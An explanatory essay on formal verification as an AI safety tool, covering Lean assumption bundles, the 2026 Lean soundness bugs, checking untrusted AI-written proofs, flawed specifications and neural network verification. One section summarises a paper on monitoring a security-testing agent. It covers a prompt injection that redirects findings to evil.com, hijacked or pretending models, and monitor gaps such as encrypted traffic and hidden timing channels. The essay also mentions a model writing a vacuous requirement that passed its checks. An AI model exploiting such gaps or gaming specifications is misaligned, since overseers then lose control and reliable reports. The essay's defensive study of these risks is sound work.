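structure Deployment where
  periods : Nat → Nat  -- periods the program counts on calendar day n
  sent    : Nat → Nat  -- dollars the program sends on day n
  spent   : Nat → Nat  -- dollars that leave the account on day n

structure TrustBundle (d : Deployment) : Prop where
  runs_as_described : ∀ n, d.sent n ≤ 1000 * d.periods n
  clock_correct     : ∀ n, d.periods n ≤ 1
  only_channel      : ∀ n, d.spent n ≤ d.sent n

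theorem daily_cap (d : Deployment) (h : TrustBundle d) (n : Nat) :
    d.spent n ≤ 1000 := by
  have h1 := h.runs_as_described n
  have h2 := h.clock_correct n
  have h3 := h.only_channel n
  omega
```

The first field of `TrustBundle` states that the real computer runs the program as described, so that the cap of $1,000 per period applies to real payments. The second rules out extra new-day signals, and the third rules out other ways to spend the firm's money. The last line calls a tactic for simple arithmetic, which combines them:

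spent ≤ sent ≤ 1,000 × periods ≤ 1,000

The theorem has the conditional form A, M ⊨ S from the first section, where the assumption A is the hypothesis `h : TrustBundle d`. The cap holds for any deployment that satisfies all three fields.

The author could instead have declared the assumption about the clock as a global axiom:

```lean
axiom clock_correct : ∀ (d : Deployment) (n : Nat), d.periods n ≤ 1
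```

The axiom is a claim about every deployment that anyone can define in Lean, including one with three periods every day. For that deployment, the axiom implies that 3 ≤ 1, which is false, so any statement can then be proved. The structure avoids this problem because a deployment with three periods a day does not satisfy `TrustBundle`, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A more careful author would declare the axiom only for the firm's own deployment. That version is consistent, but any proof in the project could then use it, and the statement of the theorem being proved would not show this. A hypothesis is part of a theorem's statement and affects only that theorem. Anyone who applies the theorem to a particular deployment has to supply a proof of `TrustBundle` for that deployment.

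The command `#print axioms` does not list a theorem's hypotheses. For `daily_cap`, it reports nothing beyond the standard axioms, so an auditor could think the theorem depends on nothing else. An auditor has to read the theorem's hypotheses as well as the list of axioms.

Naming each assumption lets the firm assign it to someone who can check it. A security engineer can look for other payment credentials, for example, and an administrator can find out who can reset the clock. Someone also has to keep checking the assumptions after the system goes live. `daily_cap` remains a valid theorem regardless of the results, but if the model has access to a saved credit card, then `only_channel` is false and the firm can lose more than $1,000 in a day.

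A bundle can also assume too much. If one of its fields were `∀ n, d.spent n ≤ 1000`, the theorem would follow immediately and the firm would learn nothing from it. A subtler example is a theorem that an agent never does harm, with a field stating that the model never proposes a harmful action. Lean would accept the proof, but the bundle would assume the only difficult part.

### When the assumptions contradict each other

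Suppose the bank charges the firm $5 a day, and somebody adds this fact to the bundle:

```lean
  bank_fee : ∀ n, d.spent n = d.sent n + 5
```

Each field is plausible on its own, but no deployment can satisfy both. Under `only_channel`, no more money leaves the account than the program sends, while under `bank_fee`, $5 more does. Lean gives no warning, and `daily_cap` still passes. Theorems that the firm never spends anything, or that 2 = 5, would also pass, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

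Any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose P and "not P" both hold, and let X be any statement. Since P holds, "P or X" holds too. But "not P" also holds, which rules out P, so X must hold.

In this example the clash is easy to see. In a bundle of fifty assumptions, it might take ten of them together to produce a contradiction. Authors can rule this out by exhibiting one case that satisfies every field. For the original bundle, without the bank fee, a proof looks like this:

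```lean
example : ∃ d : Deployment, TrustBundle d :=
  ⟨⟨fun _ => 1, fun _ => 900, fun _ => 900⟩,
   ⟨by simp, by simp, by simp⟩⟩
```

It describes an imaginary firm whose program counts one period and sends $900 every day, and whose account loses exactly that amount. Lean confirms that this firm satisfies all three fields, so they do not contradict each other. Once the bank fee is added, no such example exists, and an author who tried to construct one would soon see which two fields conflict.

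The example shows nothing about the real firm, where somebody may have reset the clock. The choice of example also matters, and a good one resembles the intended use. If the bundle contained a field saying that the program never sends money, an idle firm would satisfy it and the theorem would hold, but the theorem would be useless to a firm that has to pay bills.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) requires joint satisfiability whenever a running system moves to a new version of its software or rules. The paper treats showing that the implementation matches the formal description as a separate task.

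### Trust bundles in practice

"Trust bundle" is not a settled term. Researchers use several names for lists of this kind, and the lists differ in form.

The seL4 developers publish a page of assumptions, which need different kinds of support. Experts can review the 340 lines of assembly code, or prove them correct and take them off the list. No proof can establish that every chip leaves the factory without defects, so the assumption about hardware will always rest on testing and the manufacturer's record. Removing one assumption can also make another more important. For example, the xv6 proof does not assume a correct compiler, but it relies heavily on the official description of the RISC-V processor.

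*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses the terms "trust boundary" and "assumption surface". It concerns AI agents that attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In its example, the client allows an agent to test subdomains of example.com using only GET and HEAD, web requests that normally just fetch information. The agent may make at most 10,000 requests and may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard. A monitor checks every action the agent attempts against a formal version of these rules and blocks any that break them. If a malicious web page contains instructions to send the findings to evil.com and the agent follows them, the monitor blocks the request regardless of why the model made it.

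David and colleagues distinguish two layers of confidence. The first is that the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions as written, which Lean's kernel has checked. The second is that the theorem applies to a working system, which requires assumptions that Lean cannot check. The most important, which they call the Effect Observability Assumption, is that every real effect of the agent corresponds to an event in the formal description, and that the monitor handles each such event before it takes effect. The trusted part therefore consists of Lean's kernel, the definitions and the declared assumptions. It does not include the AI model, because the theorem covers hijacked agents and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

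The paper gives an example of what an audit of the second layer might find. An engineer could place the monitor in the operating system, where it would see every network connection. But web traffic is usually encrypted by that point, so the monitor could not tell a permitted GET request from a forbidden POST request, which sends data to a site. The assumption would be false for that rule, although Lean would still accept the theorem. The monitor has to be somewhere it can read requests before they are encrypted. David and colleagues also list what the theorem does not cover, such as messages hidden in the timing or content of permitted traffic, and mistakes in the rules themselves.

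*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents EG-VAR, a system that enters its assumptions as axioms. Ren built it to stop language models from inventing facts when they answer questions about data tables. When the model looks something up, trusted software records the result as a Lean axiom. Further axioms, which Ren calls lifts, state what the entries mean, for example that a figure in a certain column is a state's HIV incidence rate. The model must then prove its answer from these axioms. It cannot add its own, and an audit script can check the finished proof against a list of permitted kinds of axiom. Ren calls the division between trusted and untrusted parts a "trust ledger".

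EG-VAR correctly answered all 120 questions with formal versions prepared in advance, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs got 114 right. Ren also tested EG-VAR on tables with altered values, and its answers matched the altered tables every time. The system is meant to take its answers from the source, so it will label an answer "verified" even when the table is wrong.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

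Lean's kernel belongs in the trust bundle of every Lean theorem. A soundness bug is a bug that lets a checker accept a false theorem. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers and outside researchers reported at least six ways to make Lean accept a false theorem. AI models helped find all six, and five involved the kernel or the software underneath it.

| Fixed in | Where the fault was | Who found it | What other checks did |
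|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's recommended check for untrusted proofs was unaffected |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Kernel: a missing check on some data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Kernel: a faulty memory of earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
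| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Kernel: a faulty test of whether something is a statement | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Memory management in the software that runs Lean | Selsam, with internal models | Checkers that do not use this software were unaffected |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | A text-handling function outside the kernel | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Not reported |

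The first bug was the least serious. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The second bug attracted more attention because of how Kumar announced it. On 25 July, Kumar published a `sorry`-free Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. According to an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Lean's release notes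 of 28 July 2026 warn that this bug could also defeat the recommended check for untrusted proofs.

Selsam's three reports led to fixes in August. One report concerned a fault in how Lean keeps track of memory, which shows how much a kernel depends on the software around it. The fault could produce a false proof only on machines with at least 18 GB of free RAM. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 also list a higher minimum version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to wrong results. The developers added further checks, including one that makes the kernel recheck rules it has generated.

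Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" of the theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The bug behind it was that the compiled version of a function that cuts up text did not match the function's mathematical definition. The security company found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 for code review, and stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

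According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's bugs all need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from a source they do not trust. Mathematicians who write their own proofs have little reason to worry, but developers who want to accept proofs from untrusted AI models do, and AI models have been able to find these bugs. The false Collatz proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which another researcher had reported shortly before. De Moura writes that Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

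### Checking untrusted proofs

Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`. The untrusted author submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from harming the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof in a simple format. Then it tests three things outside the sandbox:

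- The theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms. The example settings on Lean's page for comparator permit just the three standard ones.
- Every kernel that the user has selected accepts the proof.

Running several kernels helps because a false proof has to get past all of them. If three kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, only one in a billion would pass all three. The events of 2026 show that the errors are often related. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, shared one of the faults that Selsam reported. Another checker, lean4lean, had the bug behind the false Collatz proof because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel's design.

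An attacker can also combine unrelated bugs. Kumar's false proof passed the official kernel because of one missing check and a week-old copy of nanoda because of a different one. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the proof needed a bug in each program, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. According to the notes for a later Lean release, some kernel bugs get past comparator unless the user adds an outside checker.

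The number of checkers has grown quickly. In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison, listed 36 written in languages from Rust to COBOL, though some were variants of one another. Its test suite includes 97 invalid proofs, all of which the official kernel rejects. This is good evidence against the return of known bugs, but the next false proof will probably look different from all 97. The arena's timings also show that people can recheck old work after a fix. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest independent checker needs about one.

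Anyone may rerun a proof checker, but very large AI-written proofs are harder to recheck because they can require a computer that few people own. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about learning Lean, a mathematician tried to compile Anthropic's genuine 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and ran out of memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

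Researchers can also prove that a checker is correct. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a Lean checker written in Lean so that its properties can be proved in Lean. The checker can check all of Mathlib and is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The proof of its correctness is partly complete, and the project has already exposed a soundness bug. Lean now comes with two checkers that its manual describes as verified.

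The manual lists assumptions that remain even with comparator and several kernels. Lean's logic must be sound, the sandbox must be secure, comparator must work correctly, and the chosen checkers must not all share a bug. The challenge file must also state the theorem that its author meant.

### Relying on the logic itself

Even a proof checker with no bugs would accept a proof of `False` if Lean's rules contradicted each other, because it checks only that each step follows those rules. Kang and Kim therefore define assurance relative to a formal system that is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. They also require people to choose the system before the statement to be proved. Otherwise anyone could obtain "assurance" of a statement by adding it as an axiom.

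If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that this limit applies to every consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic. A proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency would therefore show that Lean is inconsistent.

Mathematicians can show that one system is consistent if another is. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain form of set theory is. That theory combines the standard axioms, on which most mathematicians base their work, with axioms asserting the existence of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. The result concerns Lean's rules. The bugs of 2026 do not contradict it because they were mistakes in programs that were supposed to follow those rules.

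Nobody has proved the set theory consistent without assuming something at least as strong. The evidence for its consistency is that mathematicians have studied its axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. This is much better evidence than a firm is likely to have about its clock or its payment credentials. Many proofs about software need only a small part of Lean's logic. The payment proof uses induction and simple arithmetic, so if somebody found a contradiction in the theory of very large sets, the firm could carry out the same proof in a much weaker system.

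## From what people want to a formal specification

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement. It cannot check whether the statement says what its author wanted, because that exists only in the author's head or, at best, in an English sentence. Somebody has to check this by other means, and any mistakes they make will not show up in the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, slightly misstated

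According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The blog Xena uses it to show how easily a formal statement goes wrong. An author might write it in Lean like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To fix it, the author has to add the condition that x, y and z are greater than 0.

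Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement (unless the checker has a bug). A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author adds the missing condition but also restricts n to multiples of 4. That case has a short proof that goes back to Fermat, and Lean would accept it as a proof of `Fermat` because it treats the name only as a label.

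Code published with a paper can similarly omit the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but different result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

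Mathematicians who know Lean can usually compare a short statement with its English version quickly. But some statements are very long because Lean's library lacks the definitions they need. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

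The post points out that the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of the groups had been defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. A proof provides this kind of evidence only for statements that a small mistake would make false. It can't reveal that a safety requirement is too weak, because weakening a requirement makes it easier to prove.

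### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as a paper in English and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the paper. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error. But they say the Lean proof gives no assurance about the paper's argument, because it uses a different one.

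Researchers illustrate the problem with school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" of this that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a version in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that uses the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, but the original proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues examine two intermediate results in OpenAI's work. One concerns an operation that undoes differentiation in a certain direction. The paper controls the first m derivatives of the output using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments break the input into waves and add up a bound for each wave. The paper's bounds shrink with the cube of the frequency, which is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean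 code's bounds shrink with the fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more about the input, but the inputs in question have derivatives of every order, so the extra one is always available.

The other result bounds the effect of pressure in a large region. The paper relies on a published theorem for one step. The Lean proof avoids that theorem and reaches a different bound, which includes an additional quantity.

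Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the machine-checked theorem, since Lean has checked every step of the formal proof. But mathematicians still have to referee the paper if they want to rely on its lemmas or learn from its argument. Engineers likewise have to check an English explanation of why a verified system is safe before relying on it. If the explanation mentions a limit on each payment but the theorem covers only the daily total, they may rely on a limit that nobody has proved. As a partial remedy, *Unit* (2026), a paper on a new proof checker, proposes a report that lets readers compare the constructions and lemmas in a formal proof with those in a detailed written one.

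Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. A text might define a number as "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution". If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such number and a faithful translator should refuse, but no program can recognise every such case. The theorem rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but it does not prevent a careful reader from checking a particular translation.

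A separate dispute is over whether OpenAI answered the right question. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean cannot resolve this dispute either, because it can only check an answer to the question as somebody formalised it. Mathematicians have to decide whether that question was the one worth asking.

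### Requirements that exclude too little

Lean accepts the definition above even though no such number exists, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Any proof about the defined number is then a proof about 0. Conventions like this keep formal mathematics simple, but they can also make a safety requirement meaningless.

Suppose the firm with the payment program wants to state that it never exceeds its daily budget of $1,000. Somebody writes that the remaining budget never falls below zero:

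```lean
theorem never_overspent (d : Deployment) (n : Nat) :
    0 ≤ 1000 - d.spent n := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean defines 1,000 − 5,000 as 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. The theorem therefore holds for every deployment, including one that loses a million dollars a day, which makes it vacuous. The command that lists axioms would reveal nothing unusual. One clue is that the proof assumes nothing about the clock or other payment channels, although a proof of a real limit on the firm's spending would need such assumptions.

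More often, a requirement excludes some bad behaviour but not enough. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a small Java function. The function swaps capital and lowercase letters and returns any other character unchanged. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it.

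The same specification was also too narrow. Its precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+" and "~", so the theorem did not apply to them. The verification tool reported no errors because the function met the specification as written. The tool would also have accepted `ensures true`, a postcondition that every program meets. Repairing the specification requires strengthening the condition on the output and relaxing the condition on the input.

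### Required and permitted behaviour

A payment program that rejects every request satisfies the $1,000 daily cap but is useless. Every specification that consists only of prohibitions has the same problem. An AI agent that refuses all tasks satisfies such a specification, and so does a containment layer that blocks every action.

Gopinath deals with this by setting two bounds on a system's behaviour, an idea that he recalls using with Robert Kurshan to design communication protocols at Bell Labs. A behaviour here is a sequence of events, such as "a request for $600 arrives, and the program pays $600". Let L_system be the set of behaviours that the system can produce, L_max the set that it may produce, and L_min the set that it must be able to produce. The full requirement is

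L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

For the payment program, L_max contains every sequence in which the payments on each day total at most $1,000. L_min could contain every sequence in which all the requests are valid, fit within the cap and are paid. A program that rejects everything can produce only sequences without payments, which are all in L_max, so the right-hand inclusion holds. But it cannot produce the sequence in which it pays a request for $600, which is in L_min, so the left-hand inclusion fails.

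The two bounds must also be consistent. If the firm requires the program to pay every invoice on its due date, the program both must and must not pay an invoice for $1,500. Checking that L_min lies within L_max exposes such conflicts before anyone writes the program, but it does not show that a program can meet both bounds in practice.

The lower bound also has a weakness, because it requires only that the system *can* produce each required behaviour. Imagine a program that tosses a coin before each valid request and pays only on heads. It can produce every sequence in L_min, since the coin might always land heads, and it never exceeds the cap. It therefore meets both bounds, even though it refuses about half the requests it should pay. To exclude it, the firm needs the stronger requirement that the program pays every valid request that fits within the cap.

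Gopinath notes that such promises also depend on the system's environment. No program can pay a bill while the bank is offline, so the requirement has to state when it applies. The general theorems in his Lean development establish the upper bound, but the designers of each application must still show that their system can do what they require of it. Gopinath writes that choosing the bounds "remains a human and institutional responsibility".

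### Translation by language models

Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have used language models to translate requirements from ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents, and identified specification as the bottleneck. Models usually produce grammatically valid formulas, but many mean something different from the original text.

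Planetarium is a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for specifying a task's starting state and goal. Without special training, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best model with special training got the problem right in 34.2% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better, so the figures are more useful as a warning that output can be mostly well-formed and still mostly wrong.

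The survey reports the same pattern for temporal logic, which expresses requirements about the order of events. Leading models wrote well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study got the rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. For example, a careless translation of the rule "the agent pays only after a manager has approved" might be "whenever a manager approves, the agent eventually pays". An agent that pays every bill, approved or not, satisfies this formula. A verification tool would therefore report no violations, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

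The review gives the lowest of four evidence grades to seven of the field's nine principal claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Some of the systems it covers ask the user about ambiguous wording, and others break a long requirement into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

The problem persists with newer models. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of models separately formalise the eligibility rules for 96 clinical trials, which set numerical limits on things like age and body mass index. One model wrote a formula for who was eligible, the other wrote a program to decide eligibility, and Dafny tested whether the two always gave the same answer.

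| Models | Agreement | Direct contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in both roles | 59.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% |

In the remaining cases, one model missed conditions that the other included. Typical disagreements were about whether a limit was itself allowed ("over 18" or "18 and over"), which units applied, and how to turn a reason for exclusion into a condition for taking part. Agreement also fell as the rules became more complex. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, agreement was 78.6% for trials with one to three conditions and 15.4% for those with eight or more.

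These numbers probably exaggerate how often models misread a requirement. Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended, so some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The models also had only one attempt. Still, both versions came from the same text, so when they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A developer who had asked for only one version would have had no sign that it might be wrong.

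### Reading the statement

The simplest remedy is for a person to read the specification. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) favours this because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Miranda concedes that comparing the statement with what somebody meant is not trivial, and considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

This works less well as statements grow. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, and the remaining-budget example shows that even one line can mislead a reader who doesn't know how Lean subtracts. Readers can catch such mistakes by working through small cases. Substituting 5,000 for the amount spent makes the flaw in that theorem obvious.

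Relying on AI models to check whether formal translations are faithful has already gone wrong on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy examined that book and could not find one formalised target statement without a fatal error. Experts found these errors quickly, but they may not keep up as AI systems produce more and longer formal texts.

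### Broken systems that a specification must reject

Another way to examine a specification is to break the system on purpose, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they put old bugs back into the Signal code. If a faulty version still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. For the payment program, one might try four faulty versions:

| Faulty version | Does the $1,000 cap reject it? |
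|---|---|
| Accepts negative amounts | Yes |
| Compares each payment with $1,000 and ignores the day's total | Yes |
| Never sets the total back to 0 on a new day | No |
| Rejects every request | No |

The last two versions pay too little, so no upper limit on spending can rule them out. If the firm saw them pass, it would learn that it also needs a requirement about which bills the program must pay. The vacuous theorem about the remaining budget would be an even weaker test, since all four versions satisfy it.

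Researchers have automated the process of testing whether a specification rejects wrong answers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a method that makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and looks for an input on which the two versions give different answers. The specification should reject the changed program's answer. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong answers, such as numbers that are off by one, and a specification's score is the share it rejects.

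A high score on a test with faulty outputs shows only that the specification rejects the faults somebody tried. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a program that picks out the odd numbers in a list. An earlier method based on faulty outputs accepted a specification that did not require the numbers to stay in their original order. The method can also give a good specification a lower score, because when a task has several correct answers, changing one may produce another, which the specification rightly accepts.

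### Keeping the author away from the code

Someone who writes a specification while looking at the code may simply describe what the code does, including its bugs. For example, an author who has read the version of the payment program that accepts negative amounts might specify that the program pays a request whenever t + a is at most 1,000 and then adds a to t. The faulty program does exactly that, so the proof succeeds. An author who has seen only the firm's policy would write that each day's payments total at most $1,000. The proof would then fail, exposing the bug.

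*SpecGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to the tests in programming tasks for AI agents. It has a model write a specification from the task description and the existing code, but withholds the tests, because a specification derived from faulty tests would copy their faults. Lean can then prove that any program that follows the specification must fail a particular test. Such a proof shows that the specification and the test conflict, but someone still has to find out which is wrong.

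Authors also need to be independent of each other. In a trial run, Maji gave both models the same list of facts extracted from the text, and their results agreed on the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. That agreement was almost no evidence that the text had been read correctly, because any mistake in the list would have reached both models. In the main experiment, one program passed Dafny's check because the model had written it to call the other model's formula and return the result.

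A specification also needs protection after approval. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a process in which a person reviews the specification for intent while AI agents search for bad cases that it accepts. Those cases become permanent tests. The specification is then frozen, and software prevents the agents that write the program from editing it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the conflict and give evidence, but it cannot weaken the requirement.

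These precautions can fail together. When Moon and Varshney let a model see the code, it wrote a vacuously true requirement that passed all their automatic checks, including one that used a deliberately broken variant. Hiding the code from the requirement's author also doesn't fix a fault in the policy itself, such as the daily limit that allows $2,000 around midnight. The firm's managers can correct "$1,000 a day" once somebody points out the problem, but nobody has a comparably exact statement of what good values are.

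## Proofs about a trained network

Some narrower requirements on a network are easy to state exactly. An image classifier, for example, should not change its answer when a picture changes by an amount too small to see. Most proofs about trained weights concern requirements of this kind.

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function such as relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The last layer of a classifier produces a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

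Suppose the network assigns an image x₀ to class c. The network is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if for every image x

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the formula means that class c keeps the highest score as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in an ordinary digital image can go up or down by at most one step. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values and about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ permitted variants, so nobody can test them all.

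This property covers only inputs close to one image. It does not imply that c is the right answer, or that the network will recognise the same object in a new photograph. Some specifications cover much larger regions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called ACAS Xu in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It consists of 45 small networks, each with only five inputs, that tell an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The specifications constrain the networks' advice over whole ranges of those inputs.

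### Bounds and splits

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest way to attempt a proof is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of possible values one step at a time. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1. Each relu therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1.5.

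The network may still meet the specification despite this failure. For y to reach 2, both differences would have to equal 1 at once, but when one is positive the other is negative. Intervals lose this connection because they record a separate range for each quantity. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods work well in practice but can make "stupid mistakes" when their ranges are too wide.

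Splitting the problem into two cases fixes the proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second relu is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first relu is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 and the specification holds.

A more careful bound makes the split unnecessary here. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both relus gives

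y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike intervals, are expressed in terms of x₁ and x₂. The best current tools propagate straight-line bounds like these through the whole network. But the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer, so on larger networks the tools also have to split.

Splitting can take a lot of computation. If n relus could each receive either a positive or a negative input, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 relus, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tools reduce the number of cases with branch and bound. They compute a bound for a case, drop the case if the bound proves the specification, and split only the cases that remain.

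No known method avoids the explosion on every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, one of the first tools able to verify the ACAS Xu networks, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The reason is that relus can express logic. Let a, b and c be inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

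1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if "a or b or not c" is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up one such expression for each condition in a logic puzzle, and its output reaches the number of conditions only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all. Further relus can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this type.

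This describes the hardest cases. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100.

### How far the tools reach

The competition's regular track contained 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

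| Networks | Number of weights | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

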